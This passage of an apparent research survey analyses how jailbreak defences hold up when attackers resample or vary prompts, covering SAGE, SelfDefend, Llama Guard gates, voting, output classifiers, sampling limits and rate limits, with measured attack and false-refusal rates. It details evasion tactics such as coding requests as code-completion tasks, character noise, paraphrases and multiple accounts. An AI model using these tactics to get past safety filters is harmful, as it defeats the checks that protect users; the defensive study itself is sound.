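A related objective uses conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance that averages the worst share $\alpha$ of outcomes. Suppose one answer in a batch of 100 is unsafe and scores 0, while the rest score 1. Fixing it raises the ordinary average by 0.01. With $\alpha$ at 5%, the objective averages only the worst five answers, so fixing the unsafe one raises the average by 0.2. The training signal is 20 times as strong, but it disappears if the batch contains no unsafe answer.

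*Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) applies CVaR to reinforcement learning from human feedback. Training starts with all the data so that the model learns to write good answers, then concentrates on the worst-scoring answers. The paper reports better results than ordinary training over all prompts, not just the difficult ones. However, the worst answers in a mixed batch may come mainly from the most provocative prompts, so training could improve those answers without removing a one-in-a-thousand failure on a prompt that the model almost always refuses.

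Neither objective can penalise an unsafe answer that never appears. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) avoids this problem by forcing failures to appear. It alters the model's internal state in several ways, each chosen to bring out a different kind of harmful behaviour, and trains the model to refuse under all of them. Earlier similar methods used only one alteration per training step. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* similarly uses unsafe versions of a model to measure rare answers. Whether training on forced failures reduces $\rho$ in ordinary sampling depends on whether they resemble natural ones, and the same question of coverage applies to deep alignment.

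### What safer training costs

Removing the unsafe tail should, in principle, do little harm to the model. If training deleted only the unsafe answers and rescaled the rest, the safe answers would keep their relative probabilities and their variety. The KL divergence from the original distribution, which developers use for the penalty, would be $-\log(1-\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the original probability of an unsafe answer. For a $\rho$ of 1%, that is about 0.01. Side effects arise because training can't delete answers one at a time. It changes weights that the model also uses for harmless requests, some of which look much like harmful ones.

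*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024), which introduced the defence, measured how often models refused harmless requests from WildChat, a collection of real user conversations. The defence raised the refusal rate from 2.0% to 3.4% for one model and from 2.2% to 6.2% for another. Leaving out the part of the training that preserves existing refusals made the model relatively more robust but less capable. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* includes a term that keeps answers to harmless prompts close to the original model's, to limit unnecessary refusals.

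*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the trade-off adjustable. It trains one model for many values of $\alpha$, and the user or developer picks one when the model runs. A smaller $\alpha$ puts more weight on the worst outcomes, which should make the answers more conservative. A provider could then use a cautious setting for sensitive topics without imposing it on every conversation. The loss of variety is harder to assess. Hajra and colleagues, for instance, measured in detail how varied the unsafe answers were, but not whether their hardened models still gave varied answers to harmless questions.

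## Do filters and self-checks hold when the attacker can try again?

A provider can also leave the model unchanged and add a check around it. A classifier gate screens each request with a separate model and returns a fixed refusal if the request looks harmful. In a self-check defence, the provider asks a language model, often the protected model itself, whether the request or the answer is harmful.

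How well a check withstands repeated attempts depends on whether its verdict can change between them. Suppose two checks each miss 2% of individual attempts at harmful requests, and the model complies whenever a check misses. The first always gives the same verdict on the same request, so 2% of requests get through, however often the attacker repeats them. The second reaches a fresh verdict each time, with a 2% chance of a miss, so 87% of requests get through at least once in 100 attempts.

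### Judging and answering in one reply

Ding, Kuang and colleagues (2025) found in *Why Not Act on What You Know?* that models often recognise a harmful request and answer it anyway. Llama 3.1 8B identified every request that DeepInception had disguised in nested stories, but resisted only 34% of them when it had to reply. Their defence, SAGE, starts each prompt with instructions to check the request's meaning and structure for harm, and then either refuse or help. The model does this in a single reply and needs no further training.

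SAGE lowered the average attack success rate of seven kinds of jailbreak from 57% to 1% on Llama 3.1 8B, from 67% to 1% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 74% to 5% on Gemma 2 9B. Answers to ordinary questions lost only 0.1 to 0.3 points on a five-point quality scale.

*Depth, Not Breadth*, by Zhang, Liu and colleagues, tests SAGE against an attacker who tries again. The researchers used 100 HarmBench requests and four open models, and drew 100 answers per request at temperature 1 with no top-p limit. Their main attack, like CodeAttack, presents each request as a code-completion task. The conversion is the same every time, so all 100 answers to a request come from one prompt and differ only through random sampling. The attack therefore starts with an adversarial prompt and then samples repeatedly from the model. For comparison, they ran Best-of-N jailbreaking with its usual character noise, which produces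 100 different prompts per request.

| Model, protected by SAGE | Character noise, 100 draws | Coded request, 1 draw | Coded request, 100 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3% | 4.7% | 67% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2% | 3.2% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 1.8% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 0.2% | 15% |

Without SAGE, 100 draws per coded request succeeded on 92% to 97% of requests, so the defence still helped considerably. The one-draw results agree with the low rates Ding and colleagues reported.

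Zhang and colleagues describe the combined attack on the three smaller models as 9 to 68 times as effective as the sum of its parts. That sum adds a one-draw rate to a 100-draw rate, which makes the result seem more surprising than it is. If every request had a 4.7% chance of success per draw, coverage at 100 draws would be 99%, so 67% is well within what ordinary resampling can do. The comparison with character noise is more informative because both attacks got 100 draws.

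Many of the successes were also less harmful than the ASR suggests. A code template makes it easy for the model to fill in an outline without adding substance. GPT-5 mini, which was also the main judge, graded every successful answer under SAGE for severity. On Llama 3.1 8B, 53% of the successes contained only placeholders, filler or a restatement of the task. Counting only requests with at least one answer that gave specific, usable details reduced the number of lost requests on that model from 67 to 24 (95% interval 13 to 28). The number fell from 22 to 6 on Llama 3.3 70B, from 22 to 8 on Qwen and from 15 to 1 on Gemma.

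They recommend that defenders plan for the figure of 24. That figure still depends on one model's grading, and the evidence for that model's accuracy is indirect. Its harmfulness labels agreed fairly well with one author's on 100 answers (a kappa of 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but none of those answers came from repeated sampling or from the four models in the study.

### Fewer successful draws, as many lost requests

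On Gemma 2 9B, Zhang and colleagues compared SAGE with Llama Guard 3 8B, a classifier gate that screened the incoming prompt. In this run, 99.8% of individual draws failed under SAGE and 95.6% failed under the gate. Yet the attacker got at least one harmful answer to 12 of the 100 requests under SAGE and to 10 under the gate.

SAGE and the gate failed on about the same number of requests, but the gate failed far more often on each one. SAGE let through about 23 harmful answers out of 10,000, or roughly two for each request on which it failed at least once. The gate let through about 444, or 44 for each such request. SAGE is therefore much safer against someone who asks once, but an attacker with 100 attempts does about equally well against both.

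The counts of 12 and 10 are too close to show which defence is better. With so few successes, the number of requests they fall on depends largely on chance. When the researchers repeated an earlier SAGE run on Gemma with a different random seed, the number of lost requests fell from 15 to 8, although per-draw success hardly changed.

The gate itself blocked 92.5% of draws. The rest of the 95.6% were prompts that the gate let through but Gemma didn't answer harmfully. SAGE has no separate filter, so every refusal comes from the protected model.

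### What happens when the randomness is removed?

In SAGE, the safety verdict is part of the sampled reply, so each new sample includes a new verdict. Zhang and colleagues repeated the attack at temperature 0 to see how much this matters.

The researchers had already had the opposite problem by accident. In an early version of the study, the target ran at temperature 0 with a fixed seed and the coded prompt was always the same, so their 100 "draws" were one attempt repeated 100 times, with small differences caused by numerical noise on the server. Each stored answer looked normal, so reading them wouldn't have revealed the mistake. They found it by counting the distinct prompts, then raised the temperature to 1 and repeated the whole main experiment.

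As a check, they now recommend dividing the median number of distinct answers per request by the number of draws. After the repair, this ratio was at least 0.97 in the main experiments. A low ratio doesn't always indicate an error, because a gate that blocks every attempt returns the same refusal each time.

The temperature test compares SAGE with *SelfDefend* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), in which a second "shadow" model checks the request while the protected model prepares its answer. The shadow model always ran at temperature 0 in the test, so its verdict couldn't change with the protected model's temperature. The table gives the number of requests lost out of 100 at temperature 1, then at temperature 0.

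| Model | No defence | SAGE | SelfDefend | Net fall, SAGE | Net fall, SelfDefend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96 → 83 | 59 → 16 | 21 → 13 | 59 points | 25 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 97 → 74 | 12 → 0 | 21 → 17 | 76 points | −5 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98 → 86 | 17 → 1 | 20 → 16 | 82 points | 8 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 95 → 81 | 25 → 14 | 18 → 15 | 29 points | 2 points |

The last two columns are "net of the control", meaning they subtract the fall that also occurred without a defence. For example, on Llama 3.1 8B, removing the randomness reduced SAGE's losses by 73%, from 59 requests to 16, and the undefended model's losses by 14%, so the net fall is 59 percentage points. A negative number means that losses fell less with the defence than without it.

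(SAGE lost 67 requests on Llama 3.1 8B in the first experiment and 59 here because the researchers had corrected an error in the code template in between. Numbers from different rounds aren't directly comparable.)

SAGE's net fall was larger than the other defence's on all four models. But on the 70B model, the 27-point gap between the two could be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from −7 to 60. SAGE's net fall on that model is more clearly above zero, with an interval from 3 to 52.

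SelfDefend's judge was already at temperature 0, so its verdict was arguably bound to stay the same. Zhang and colleagues reply that the design doesn't determine the size of the effect. For SAGE, the net fall was 1.9 to 6.8 times as large as the fall in the undefended model's losses.

But the test doesn't prove that a changing verdict caused the difference. Greedy decoding removes any success that depends on an unlikely answer, whether or not the model checks itself. The LAA attack on Llama-2-7B, for instance, lost most of its successes at temperature 0, even though the model had no self-check. SAGE makes harmful answers rare, while the undefended models complied with the coded request about half the time, so one would expect attacks on SAGE to lose more of their successes anyway. A better control would be an undefended prompt that succeeds as rarely as the attack does under SAGE. Zhang and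 colleagues acknowledge that they measured sensitivity to temperature and didn't isolate its cause.

### A verdict the model may not act on

SAGE also depends on the model refusing after it has found harm. At temperature 1, Qwen and Gemma opened 97% of their replies to the coded requests with a refusal. Llama 3.3 70B did so in 70% and Llama 3.1 8B in 33%. The 8B model often carried out the safety analysis as if it were part of the task, then continued without refusing. The number of lost requests rose as the refusal rate fell, from 12 on Gemma to 59 on Llama 3.1 8B.

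Requiring an explicit verdict after the analysis weakened SAGE on all four models, although Zhang and colleagues had predicted that it would strengthen SAGE. On Qwen, lost requests rose from 22 to 86. Asking for a verdict without any analysis raised lost requests on Gemma from 8 to 64. Small changes to the instructions can therefore matter more than the choice of model, and a provider can't assume that a sensible-looking edit is safe.

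A separate judge was more consistent than models checking themselves. In another round, SelfDefend's shadow model blocked 81% to 82% of attempts on each of the three smaller models. When those models instead reviewed their own finished answers, they blocked from 19% of attempts (Qwen) to 74% (Gemma).

### One prompt many times, or many prompts?

Unlike character noise, the coded request changes the form of the request and keeps the prompt fixed. To separate the effects of these two differences, Zhang and colleagues tested further combinations on Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows how many of the 100 requests were lost within 100 draws.

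| Prompt | Distinct prompts per request | No defence | SAGE | Llama Guard gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1 | 52 | 7 | 5 |
| Character noise | 100 | 89 | 3 | 16 |
| Paraphrases | about 100 | 69 | not tested | 52 |
| Coded request | 1 | 95 | 67 | 13 |
| Coded paraphrases | about 100 | 99 | 74 | 57 |

The 52% in the first row is for plain repeated sampling. It is close to the 56% that Beyer and colleagues measured on the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, with the same temperature and number of draws but a different judge. Nguyen and colleagues left open whether the extra successes from repeated sampling are harmful answers that training had only suppressed or incoherent text that the judge mistakes for harmful answers. The agreement between the two results makes suppressed answers the more likely explanation, though neither study had people check all the answers.

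Both defences stopped most of these attacks. Repeating the same prompt succeeded for only 7 requests under SAGE and 5 under the gate, so an attacker facing either defence has good reason to change the prompt as well.

SAGE failed mainly because of the request's form. With one fixed prompt, coding the request raised losses from 7 to 67, an increase of 60 (95% interval 49 to 70). Varying the coded prompt added only 7 more, which could be chance. The gate failed mainly because the prompt varied. Varying the coded prompt raised losses from 13 to 57, an increase of 44 (95% interval 34 to 54). Coding the paraphrases raised losses only from 52 to 57, which could also be chance.

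Resampling one prompt achieves little against the gate because its verdicts rarely change between draws. With the fixed coded prompt, the gate blocked 86 requests on every draw, let 10 through on every draw, and gave mixed verdicts on only four. Even a thousand draws would help the attacker little with most of the blocked requests. SAGE has no such limit, and its losses were still rising at 100 draws.

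Each new prompt, by contrast, gives the attacker another chance to get past the gate. Only 2.6% of the character-noise prompts got through, but they covered 53 different requests. Llama 3.1 8B then gave a harmful answer to 16 of those requests, whereas 13 of the 14 requests that got through in coded form produced a harmful answer. The model's own refusal training still matters for prompts that pass the gate.

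Which classifier lets fewer requests through also depends on the kind of variation. A gate built on Llama Guard let through 86 requests with paraphrases and 53 with character noise, while one built on WildGuard let through 67 with paraphrases and 93 with character noise. A provider that tests a gate with only one kind of variation could easily choose the wrong classifier.

Standardising capital letters, spacing and special characters first didn't solve the problem, because the letters were still scrambled and all 100 noisy versions of each request remained distinct. Without a gate, this cleaning even raised the success rate of a single noisy prompt from 11.3% to 15.0%, presumably because the model could read the request more easily.

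A formal guarantee can also fail to cover an attacker who tries again. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) provides a statistical certificate for a guardrail that uses a language model as its judge. The certificate doesn't cover someone who sends repeated variants, so the paper tests that case separately with altered versions of 30 malicious inputs.

### Taking a vote

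If a single verdict is unreliable, a provider can combine several. SemanticSmooth rewrites the request in several ways, gets an answer to each version and takes a majority vote. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) introduced the method and, from tests on three models and three attacks, claims the best trade-off between robustness and ordinary performance among the defences it compared. Zhang and colleagues tested SemanticSmooth with five rewrites against the coded request.

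| Model | Per-draw success, no defence | Per-draw success, SemanticSmooth | Coverage at 100, no defence | Coverage at 100, SemanticSmooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.0% | 32.6% | 95% | 93% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.7% | 33.1% | 96% | 92% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 51.7% | 2.8% | 97% | 54% |

On Llama and Qwen, SemanticSmooth removed a third of the successful draws but protected only two to four more requests. Its rewrites are random, so each attempt gets a new vote, and an attacker who loses one can try again. It did much better on Gemma. The results on all three models may be too favourable, because the judge that cast the votes was given the original request, which a real provider facing a coded prompt wouldn't have.

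Voting can also take place before the model answers. In *Defense Against the Dark Prompts*, Armstrong, Franklin and colleagues (2025) had a separate model evaluate each prompt 5 or 25 times. Each "harmful" verdict adds two points and each "safe" verdict subtracts one. The system blocks the prompt if the total is positive, so two "harmful" verdicts out of five are enough to block it.

Voting over several evaluations makes random misses much rarer. If each evaluation misses a particular prompt 20% of the time, a five-verdict vote will miss it only 0.7% of the time. But voting can't correct a judge that is usually wrong about a prompt. If the judge flags the prompt only 10% of the time, the prompt passes 92% of five-verdict votes and nearly all 25-verdict votes.

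The defence blocked all 1,045 successful prompts that Hughes and colleagues published from their Best-of-N attacks, and at least 99.5% of the altered prompts in each of three other sets. It worked about as well with the small Llama 3 8B as with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Of 250 ordinary prompts, the Llama version wrongly blocked one and the Claude version none.

Armstrong and colleagues expect this to make Best-of-N about 500 times harder, not impossible. Their estimate assumes that the defence is about equally likely to miss any altered prompt. But three of the few prompts that got through in their tests were variants of the same request, so the attack may remain easy for some requests and become far more than 500 times harder for others. The tests also used ready-made prompts, not ones that an attacker had adapted to the new defence.

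### Screening the answers

An output classifier checks the model's answer instead of the request, so it can catch harm that a disguised prompt hides. But repeated sampling is harder for an output classifier to handle than for an input gate. In a pure response-diversity attack, the gate checks the same text every time, while the classifier has to check a different answer on each draw. The attacker can keep sampling until a harmful answer is worded in a way the classifier misses.

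Suppose 1% of answers are harmful and the classifier independently misses 5% of those. The chance of getting a harmful answer past it is 0.05% per draw, or 39% over 1,000 draws. The attacker needs 20 times as many draws as without the classifier. If the misses instead all concern one kind of harm, the classifier blocks every other kind but gives no protection against that one.

Armstrong and colleagues also tried their method on answers. With Llama 3 8B, it blocked only 760 of the answers to 1,000 successful jailbreaks, although they suspect that some of the rest weren't very harmful. But the answer check caught all three successful jailbreaks that the prompt check had missed, which is some evidence for using both checks.

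Anthropic has published larger tests of classifiers trained for this purpose. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that adding input and output classifiers to Claude 3.5 Sonnet reduced jailbreak success to less than 5%, compared with 86% for a model with only safety training. This rate doesn't show how many requests would eventually get through if the attacker kept trying.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) gives more direct evidence about repeated attempts. Participants searched for universal jailbreaks, which work for many requests, and tested them on eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the older system, about one per 53,000. A newer "exchange classifier" reads the answer together with the conversation before it, which helps when the answer uses a code or metaphor that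 looks harmless by itself. Participants found two vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries against this system, one per 113,000.

Those are far more attempts than in the academic tests, and people were actively looking for weaknesses. But the improvement over the older system is uncertain. At the old rate, 226,000 queries would have uncovered about four vulnerabilities, and chance alone would produce two or fewer about a fifth of the time. The figures also don't measure the success rate per sampled response, because the participants varied their prompts and one universal jailbreak can unlock many harmful answers.

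### Should screening be separate from answering?

Zhang and colleagues advise providers to screen in a deterministic call, separate from the one that answers. Their results support part of this advice. When the verdict is fixed, repeating the same prompt gives the attacker no new chance, and their gate lost only 9 or 10 requests on each of the three smaller models in the temperature test.

But a separate judge isn't always better. At temperature 1, SelfDefend lost 21 requests on Gemma and 20 on Qwen, while SAGE lost 12 and 17. A second self-check, LLM Self Defense, has the protected model review its own answer in a separate call. It lost 88 requests on Llama 3.1 8B, 58 on Gemma and 97 on Qwen, far more than SAGE on every model. The judge's accuracy seems to matter at least as much as whether it is separate. A fixed judge can also repeat the same mistake, as the gate did with the ten coded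 requests it let through every time.

Zhang and colleagues measured only the attacks, not how the extra call affects delay, computing costs or harmless requests. Wang and colleagues measured some of these effects for SelfDefend. In a test with 805 ordinary prompts, a version based on GPT-4 reduced the share that got through by 2.8%. A smaller judge they trained for the task delayed ordinary prompts by at most 0.01 seconds on average, because the two models run at the same time. The provider still has to pay for the second model on every request. Ordinary prompts are also an easy test, since false refusals are more likely for questions that merely sound dangerous.

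Filters make more errors in harder settings. In tests for AI agents that use tools, *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) found that Llama Guard 3 8B caught 85% of a curated set of violations and wrongly blocked 9% of acceptable cases. On a set of prompt injections, it caught only 54% and wrongly blocked 10% of acceptable cases.

*SkillHarm* (2026) tested two newer models as guardrails against agent attacks that use malicious skill files. GPT-5.6 Terra missed 4% of one kind of successful attack and 12% of another, but it also blocked 40% to 42% of the runs in which no attack had succeeded. Claude Sonnet 5 missed more of the successful attacks, 36% to 44%, but blocked only 14% to 26% of the other runs. These guardrails checked every step, so each run had many chances to trigger a false alarm. A 2% chance of a false alarm per step would stop a third of harmless 20-step runs. A chatbot that screens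 each request once has less of this problem, so the rates don't carry over to it directly.

Zhang and colleagues suggest combining a gate with SAGE, since the two have different weaknesses. The gate let through only 14 of the 100 requests in the fixed coded form, so SAGE behind it could fail on at most those 14, instead of the 67 it fails on alone. They didn't test the combination, and it might help much less against coded paraphrases, which succeeded on 74 requests against SAGE and 57 against the gate. False refusals would also add up. If each layer wrongly refused a different 5% of harmless requests, the two together would refuse 10%.

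## What do limits on sampling settings and repeated attempts achieve?

A provider can also restrict the sampling settings and the number of attempts, without retraining the model or running a second one. In the formula $1-(1-\rho)^N$, lowering the temperature or top-p changes $\rho$, the chance that a single answer is unsafe, and limiting attempts caps $N$.

In the earlier example with three opening tokens, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 would make the attacker draw nearly 50 times as many answers to get the compliant opening, and a top-p of 0.9 would rule out that opening.

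The same settings make harmful responses more common when the model is more likely to answer a request than refuse it. If a model has a 60% chance of starting its response by complying and a 40% chance of refusing, the chance of compliance rises to 69% at temperature 0.5 and 100% under greedy decoding. Greedy decoding makes repeated attempts nearly useless, but it also produces the unsafe answer every time if that answer is the most likely one. An adversarial prompt can make the unsafe answer the most likely. At temperature 0, the undefended models that Zhang and colleagues tested still gave harmful answers to 74 to 86 of 100 coded requests.

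### Leakage per query

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, tried to put a general price on variety. They treat an attack as an attempt to learn something about the model. $Z$ is what the attacker sees after one query, and $T$ is the property they want to know, such as whether an attack works or what a hidden system prompt says. The leakage is the mutual information between the two, measured in bits:

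$$I(Z;T) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{p(Z,T)}{p(Z)\,p(T)}\right]$$

If the reply is unrelated to the property, the leakage is zero. If the property is a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, a reply that always reveals the answer leaks one bit, and a reply that points to the right answer 60% of the time leaks about 0.03 bits.

According to the paper's main theorem, an attacker who accepts a failure probability of $\varepsilon$ needs at least

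$$N_{\min} \ge \frac{\log_2(1/\varepsilon)}{I(Z;T)}$$

queries. For yes-or-no properties this can't be right as printed. With a leakage of one bit and an $\varepsilon$ of 1%, the formula demands seven queries, although a single reply has already settled the question. Kaneko and Baldwin also derive a version for a property with $K$ possible values, which is sound if the values are equally likely:

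$$N_{\min} \ge \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\log_2 K - 1}{I(Z;T)}$$

Suppose the hidden system prompt is one of $2^{20}$ equally likely texts, about a million, and the attacker accepts a 10% chance of failure. The attacker must then learn at least $0.9 \times 20 - 1 = 17$ bits. This takes at least 170 queries at 0.1 bits per query, and at least 340 at 0.05 bits.

An attacker who resamples an unchanged request isn't trying to learn anything from the responses, though. Even if a refusal leaks no information, the next draw has the same chance $\rho$ of being unsafe. To reduce the chance of failure to $\varepsilon$, the attacker needs about $\ln(1/\varepsilon)/\rho$ draws, or roughly 4,600 when $\rho$ is 0.1% and $\varepsilon$ is 1%. A provider could reduce the leakage without changing $\rho$, and the attacker would then need just as many draws as before.

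The experiments covered GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, three OLMo 2 models and two Llama 4 models. The attacks tried to extract system prompts, obtain harmful answers, or recover text that the researchers had made a model unlearn, with at most 2,000 queries each. For GCG and PAIR, which adapt to the model's replies, the number of queries needed was inversely proportional to the estimated leakage, so half the leakage meant about twice the queries. This relationship did not appear for a third attack, which paraphrased the request until a version worked. Paraphrasing is the closest of the three to plain resampling, so the relationship is little guide to response-diversity attacks.

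### Did less randomness cause the extra queries?

Kaneko and Baldwin then lowered the temperature from 1.0 to 0.3 and, separately, top-p from 0.95 to 0.5. Less varied output leaked less, and the attacks took more queries. They describe this increase as exponential, but under their own law, halving the leakage only doubles the queries. They also describe both lower settings as outside the usual range for deployed services, so a provider that stayed within that range would get a smaller reduction in leakage.

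The paper presents the sweep as isolating the causal effect of randomness. The sweep gives evidence that changing the setting affects these attacks, but it doesn't show that safer answers are the reason, because the attacks themselves depend on sampling from the target. When GCG had no access to the logits, it estimated token probabilities by sampling, and those estimates presumably get worse as the output becomes less varied. PAIR used the target's replies as feedback for its next prompt, and the paraphrasing attack used the target to write the paraphrases. A lower temperature could therefore have slowed the search for a good prompt while leaving the final answers about as unsafe as before.

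The sweep's results are also averages over the seven models, which could hide a model whose results moved in the opposite direction. A cleaner test would fix the prompts in advance, vary only the temperature of the answers, and report $\rho$ for each model.

Adaptive attackers seemed to benefit greatly from seeing more than the model's answer. An attack took about a thousand queries when only the answer was visible, about a hundred when the logits were also shown, and a few dozen when the model's full reasoning was shown. Hiding the logits and reasoning is a sensible precaution against prompt search, but it doesn't protect against attackers who repeatedly send the same prompt.

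### Which services still let users choose?

Several of the newest commercial models no longer let users change the sampling settings. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers have to remove temperature, top-p and requests for token probabilities whenever the model reasons before answering. Some GPT-6 models can run without reasoning, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol can't. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit temperature, top-p and top-k. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, the same three settings can cause an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, but the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 still accepts non-default values.

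| Model | Can users set temperature and top-p? |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning turned off |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Mythos 5.2 | No |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Setting them can cause an error |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes |

The evidence for Google's models is less direct. Code examples in TanStack's *Moving Sampling Options into modelOptions*, documentation for an independent software library, pass temperature and top-p to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

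Neither company's guide gives a reason for these restrictions, so they may not be meant as a defence against jailbreaks. Anthropic lowered its default top-p from 0.999 to 0.99 in 2025 to get better answers and fewer errors when the model uses tools, according to its *Release Notes*. Watermarking is another possible motive. Text that Sonnet 4.6 generates with non-default settings may lack the hidden pattern that marks it as Claude's. Anthropic acknowledges this but doesn't link it to the restrictions on newer models.

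Removing sampling controls such as temperature leaves the provider's default settings in place. If those settings sample at random, the attacker can still draw a new answer each time and loses only the option of making the answers more varied than usual. OpenAI's guide doesn't mention requests for several completions at once. Forbidding them would make the attacker resend the prompt for every answer, which costs a little more and uses up the rate limit sooner, but it wouldn't change $\rho$.

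Rejecting requests in which the user supplies the beginning of the model's reply may matter more for PDPS, which needs the model to continue partial answers. Fable 5.2 does this, according to Anthropic's documentation. The restriction blocks the obvious way to resume an answer and also stops an attacker from supplying a compliant opening.

### Ten tries each

Limits on attempts work on any model behind an interface, whatever its sampling settings. If $\rho$ is 0.1% and each account gets ten tries at a request, an attacker with one account succeeds about 1% of the time. The table shows how this rate rises as the attacker opens more accounts, and how it changes if the provider also makes unsafe answers ten times rarer.

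| Accounts, ten tries each | $\rho$ = 0.1% | $\rho$ = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |

An attacker with a thousand accounts more than regains the original odds of success. If unsafe answers become ten times rarer, the attacker needs ten times as many accounts for the same odds, so the two kinds of defence multiply each other's effect. The protection depends on how hard accounts are to get. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2 through Anthropic's interface without special approval, while Claude Mythos 5.2, which has the same capabilities, is available only to organisations that Anthropic has verified. Getting access through a hundred verified organisations is much harder than getting a hundred email addresses.

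Ordinary rate limits are weaker than the table suggests, because they reset. At ten requests a minute, a thousand attempts take 100 minutes. A limit of ten a day would spread them over 100 days, but it would make the service useless to most customers. Providers could apply the stricter limit only to requests that a classifier has flagged as harmful.

On Claude Opus 5.5, a request that the safety classifiers decline counts against an attacker's rate limit whether or not Anthropic charges for it, according to Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5*. Since September 2026, Anthropic has again charged for refusals that arrive before any output in three categories, including biology, where it finds few false alarms. Such refusals remain free in other categories.

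The price of repeated attempts is a small obstacle. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so a thousand attempts, each with a 100-token request and a 500-token answer, would cost about $21, excluding reasoning tokens. The total could be lower because refusals are usually shorter than 500 tokens.

### Recognising the same attacker

Plain repeated sampling should be the easiest jailbreak to detect, since the attacker sends the same text hundreds of times and gets mostly refusals. A provider could compare each request with earlier ones, or count how often the model or a classifier has refused each account. If the provider suspends an account after ten refusals and $\rho$ is 0.1%, the attacker needs about 100 accounts on average to get one unsafe answer.

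The provider could also store its first answer and return it whenever the same text arrives. This would reduce $N$ to 1 for an unchanged request, even across accounts. But if the first answer were unsafe, everyone who asked later would get it too. An attacker could also get around the stored answer by changing one character. Matching similar texts instead of identical ones would help, but scrambled letters and paraphrases make that harder, as they did for the classifier gates that Zhang and colleagues tested.

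Counting refusals causes false alarms. A business that sends 100,000 harmless requests a day will get 100 refusals if 0.1% of them are wrongly refused, far more than a careful attacker would. A better rule would also consider the share of requests that are refused and how similar those requests are. Such a rule is harder to apply to companies that resell access, because one account may carry the traffic of thousands of people.

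Anthropic introduced user profiles in October 2026 partly for this situation. It says they let a reseller identify which customer each request is for, so that a restriction or ban can apply to one customer instead of the whole company. Anthropic also requires 30-day data retention for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which would allow it to look for patterns across many days, although its guide doesn't give that as the purpose. These arrangements make it possible to act against a particular user, but they aren't evidence that anyone detects repeated sampling. No one seems to have published measurements of how often providers catch repeated attempts within one account, let alone across many, so the benefit of detection can still only be calculated.

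### Who pays for less variety?

None of these restrictions apply to people who download a model. The developer can still train the model to reduce $\rho$ before releasing it, but can't rate-limit the copies afterwards.

The limits instead burden customers of commercial services. Someone who wants ten different slogans or a fresh draft of a story needs varied answers, but the Llama model that Beyer and colleagues tested repeated itself more at low temperatures. *Less Diverse, Less Safe* found that less variety can also make systems that pick the best of several candidates less safe.

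Users who want less variety than the default can't have that either. In the forum post *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?*, a developer asked what could replace temperature 0 for nearly repeatable output. Sampling settings for Claude Opus 4.7 are ignored when requests go through the gateway service OpenRouter, according to its *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*. A program that asks for temperature 0 there gets the default without an error, which makes the problem harder to notice.

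Limits on sampling settings and repeated attempts also affect safety work. Zhang and colleagues advise providers to screen requests with a deterministic judge, but a company can't set the judge's temperature to 0 if it is built on a model with fixed sampling settings. Outside researchers can't raise the temperature of such a model to bring out rare failures, and a strict limit on attempts would stop them from drawing enough answers to find those failures at the default setting. The model would then look safer to a researcher who keeps to one account than to an attacker who uses a thousand accounts to get around the limit.
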